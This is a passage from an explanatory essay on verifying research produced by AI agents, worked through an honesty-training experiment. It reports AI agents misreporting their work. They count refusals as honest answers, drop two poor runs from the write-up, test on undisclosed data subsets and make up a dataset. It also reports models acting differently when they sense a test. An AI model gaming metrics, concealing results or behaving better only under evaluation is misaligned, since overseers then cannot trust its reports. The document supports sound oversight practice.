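By the sixth week, the agents have tried 30 versions of the method and drafted a well-written conclusion. They report that the share of conversations with lies fell from 40% to 22% on the practice set. On the hidden test, it falls only from 41% to 30%. Some of the larger drop on the practice set is probably luck, because the agents chose the version with the best practice score.

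The draft also reports that honesty on the hidden test rose from 59% to 70%. Elena checks this by scoring the raw conversations again. She works from the written definition of deception and does not look at the agents' code, since reading it first could lead her to repeat its mistakes. She gets these results:

| | Control model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lied | 205 (41%) | 150 (30%) |
| Answered honestly | 245 (49%) | 250 (50%) |
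| Refused to answer | 50 (10%) | 100 (20%) |

The agents' script had counted every answer that wasn't a lie as honest, including refusals. Lies did fall by 11 points, as Dev predicted, but honest answers rose by only one point, short of the five he had required. The method mostly taught the model to avoid the question. A reviewer who only ran the script would have reproduced the agents' numbers.

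Elena rebuilt only the scoring, because every result depends on it and it takes much less time than the training. In a fuller rebuild, someone else would write the training code too.

Could a second AI do the rebuilding? It would be far cheaper: Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. The risk is that both AI systems make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often that happens. If two checkers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors:

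chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two checkers each accept 30% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both then accept a given false claim 16.6% of the time. Switching the second checker to a different model family might cut the correlation to 0.26, which lowers that rate to 14.5%. A second checker from the same family that accepts only 20% of false claims lowers it to 12.6%, if the correlation stays at 0.36. In this example, using a more accurate second checker helps more than switching model families.

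Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in tests of 15 models. Pairs of models judged the same claims, and the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when the researchers read the verdicts another way. They warn that errors may overlap more when one model judges text that another has written. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

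If Elena uses an AI checker, she can catch some of its errors without knowing the right answers. In separate conversations, she asks it whether the trained model lied less often than the control model, and whether it did not. A checker that agrees with both statements must be wrong about one. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. The method can't expose a checker that is consistently wrong, so Elena should still do the main rebuild herself and use the AI as an extra check.

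### Tracing claims to the raw data

Farid next traces the draft's five most important claims back to their source files. One claim is that the method worked in all three training runs. The logs contain five runs, and the agents had left out two because the scores were poor. Dev's plan required the write-up to include every run, so the omission is clearly a fault.

The best evidence for this check also comes from Luo and colleagues. They had an AI auditor look for four kinds of methodological flaw in research by the two automated systems. The auditor judged whether a flaw was present with 51% accuracy when it saw only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and with 74% accuracy when it also saw the logs and code. The auditor was a language model, so human readers might gain more or less from seeing them.

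Luo and colleagues also found undisclosed changes to the data. They had mislabelled 30% of the test examples in some runs, so a properly tested method should have scored no more than about 70%. One system reported 71%. Its code showed that it had tested on only part of the data, which its paper did not mention. In another run, the system made up a dataset to save time, and its paper did not mention that either.

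Newer models can also misdescribe their work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post about a few days of tests, the author at first thought that Claude Fable 5.2 was almost unbelievably honest and that the automatic graders had wrongly flagged it for cheating. The author then looked more closely and found that the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the differences mattered. Someone who read only the descriptions would have concluded that the graders were wrong.

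The team can't trace every claim, so it has to choose which ones to check. A simple rule is to multiply the chance of an error by the hours it would waste. If a chart for the weekly meeting has a 20% chance of being wrong and a mistake would waste an hour, the expected loss is 12 minutes. If the scoring script has a 10% chance of being wrong and a mistake would ruin 300 hours of work, the expected loss is 30 hours. The script therefore needs far more checking, even if it looks more finished than the chart. These probabilities are guesses, but rough guesses are enough here because the hours at stake differ so much.

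This rule guards against reviewing whatever looks unfinished and passing whatever reads smoothly. The laboratory findings on ease and effort make that risk plausible, but no experiment has compared ways for researchers to divide their reviewing time. Bowkis and colleagues suggest requiring agents to point out their important decisions, which could make the rule easier to apply. An agent could list the ten choices that most affected the result and where each appears in the code. Elena would still have to look for choices the agent left out.

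### Planted errors

Elena found the scoring mistake, but she doesn't know what she missed. To help her estimate what share of mistakes she misses, Farid inserts five known mistakes into copies of the agents' work each week before she reviews them. He keeps a list and removes any she hasn't found as soon as the review is over. Elena knows he does this, but not where the mistakes are.

After eight weeks, Elena has caught 30 of the 40 planted errors, a miss rate of 25%. With so few errors, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 40%. Planting 160 errors and getting the same rate would narrow it to between 19% and 32%. If only ten errors had been planted and she had caught them all, her miss rate could still be as high as 28%. Even these intervals are a little too narrow if her results vary from week to week, because errors she checks on the same afternoon, when she is tired, are not independent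 tests.

The overall rate can also hide a weakness. Suppose her results break down like this:

| Where Farid planted the error | Caught | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, such as a wrong sign | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| Data, such as a practice question in the training set | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| Analysis or interpretation, such as a claim wider than the evidence | 7 | 6 | 46% |

The last rate is very uncertain, with an interval from 23% to 71%, but it is still a reason to give the interpretation to a second reviewer and to spend less of Elena's time on code.

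The miss rate also gives a rough estimate of how many genuine errors remain. During the same reviews, Elena found 12 mistakes that the agents had made themselves:

errors remaining = errors found × miss rate ÷ (1 − miss rate)

If the checks found 12 errors and the miss rate is 25%, then 12 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or four, errors remain in the work. Over the whole interval for the miss rate, the number remaining is between two and eight.

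This calculation assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, and they probably aren't. Farid planted mistakes that a person would think of, but training on human approval may have left the agents prone to mistakes that reviewers miss. If Elena misses 60% of the agents' mistakes, the 12 she found imply that another 18 remain. The number of remaining errors calculated from the planted ones is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

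Farid could make the test more realistic by having an agent write half of the planted errors, with instructions to make them hard to notice. If Elena missed 15% of Farid's errors and 45% of the agent's, she would know that her average understates how often she misses the harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger version as future research but don't report having run it. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help.

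Farid should also count how often Elena reports a fault in sound work, since she could catch all 40 planted errors by objecting to everything.

### Assumptions that all the results share

Dev now has three results that agree. Lies fell on the practice set, on the hidden test and in an automated audit in which another AI model invented the situations. Before treating them as three pieces of evidence, the team lists what they have in common:

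| Assumption | Results that depend on it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves the same when it thinks it is in a test | all three | use conversations copied from real use |
| The neutral answer shows what the model believes | practice set and hidden test | ask the neutral question in several ways |
| The AI judge labels lies correctly | all three, if they use the same judge | have a person label a random sample |
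| Short conversations predict behaviour in longer work | all three | give the model tasks that last for hours |

The list shows which extra experiment would add most. A fourth set of short, artificial conversations would depend on all the same assumptions, so it would add very little. The list can't include assumptions that nobody on the team has noticed, so Farid, who has not worked on the experiments, should write his own version before he sees Dev's.

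The first assumption looks the weakest. In a November 2026 note, METR reported that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from tests of ability, often because the setting looks fake. When peralice added a line to one test saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. A team that had tested only the older model could have concluded that models don't behave differently when they know they are being tested.

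Developers' own reports may not show how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit records that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had affected a choice. But the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

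Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. Contrary to what people might expect, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its score, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered it. This may fit with peralice's result, because the added line hinted at the test's purpose as well as revealing the test. Dev therefore can't correct for the gap between tests and real use by subtracting a fixed amount from his scores.

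He can decide in advance what would change his mind. The team writes down that it will withdraw the claim that the method makes the model less deceptive if lies fall by less than 5.5 points in realistic conversations, which is half the 11-point fall in the hidden test. Elena then builds 2,000 conversations from records of real use and runs both models on them. The control model lies in 36% and the trained model in 34%, a fall of two points, with an interval from a rise of one point to a fall of five.

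The whole interval is below 5.5, so the team withdraws the claim. It can still report that the method reduced lies in artificial tests, mainly by making the model refuse to answer, and that the effect was small or absent in realistic conversations. The agents' draft had said the method made the model substantially less deceptive. Without a rule written beforehand, Dev might have explained away the last result, because three earlier results had supported his view.

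### Costs, priorities and the time saved

The table lists the checks in order of priority for a small team. The hours are rough guesses for this project and include everyone's time.

| Check | Hours | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predictions and analysis fixed in advance | 4 | Chen and colleagues used it, but did not isolate its effect |
| 2. Hidden test, used once | 16 | agents in several studies exploited scores they could see |
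| 3. Main claims traced to raw data | 6 | an AI auditor did much better with logs and code |
| 4. Key result rebuilt by a person | 12 | indirect, from studies of errors that AI models share |
| 5. Shared assumptions listed and one tested | 14 | tests in which models' behaviour depended on what they thought was being tested |
| 6. Planted errors | 12 | a proposal by Bowkis and colleagues, untested |
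| 7. Estimates and time logs | 4 | METR's first trial, where people's estimates were badly wrong |
| 8. Value rated by someone else | 2 | METR's recommendation, untested |
| 9. Some tasks randomly assigned to no AI | 10 | METR's trials, though a small team learns little from it |

The team has to do the first two checks at the start because it can't add them later. Dev can't predict results he has already seen, and the test is no longer hidden once the agents have seen it. The next two can wait until there is a result worth checking. The first four take 38 hours in total, about a week of one person's time, and a team that can't spare more should stop there. A team whose conclusion will influence the release of a model should also do the fifth, which changed the conclusion most in this project.

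Planted errors are more useful to a team that reviews AI work all year than to one with a single project, because the estimate they provide improves as more are planted. The checks on speed come last because they don't affect whether the conclusion is right. A team with a fixed deadline might move the time logs earlier, since overestimating how much AI helps would leave it short of time for everything else.

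One objection to these checks is that they use up the time AI saves. The nine checks take 80 hours, which is 40% of the 200 that Dev and Elena hoped to save. If AI saves them only 80 hours, the checks will use all of it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among the respondents who said AI saved them time, 46% spent over a quarter of that time checking what it had produced. In the paper's own experiment, agents took a few weeks to produce research that Gusev and Bernal Neira expect would take months to review.

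The 80-hour total overstates the extra checking that AI requires, though. Fixing predictions in advance, hiding the test, rebuilding the key result and examining the assumptions would all be good practice even if Dev had written every line himself. Those four checks take 46 hours, and the remaining 34 are mainly due to the use of AI.

Whether the checks are worthwhile also depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. The six checks on correctness take 64 hours. Suppose the unchecked conclusion has a 20% chance of being seriously wrong, and the checks would catch three-quarters of such errors. They would then prevent a serious error 15% of the time, and would save time on average if an error would waste more than 64 ÷ 0.15, or about 430 hours. One colleague who spent three months building on a false result would lose more than that. A mistaken belief that a model is honest could do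 far more harm if it contributed to the model's release.

The objection is right that low-stakes work, such as an internal chart, doesn't warrant written predictions and a hidden test, and that people can't check everything agents produce. But agents are cheap to run, so the team loses little by leaving most of their output unused. Dev could have the agents try 30 methods, then check one thoroughly and treat the other 29 as ideas for later. He would finish fewer results than the agents can write up, but he might still finish more than he could have without them.
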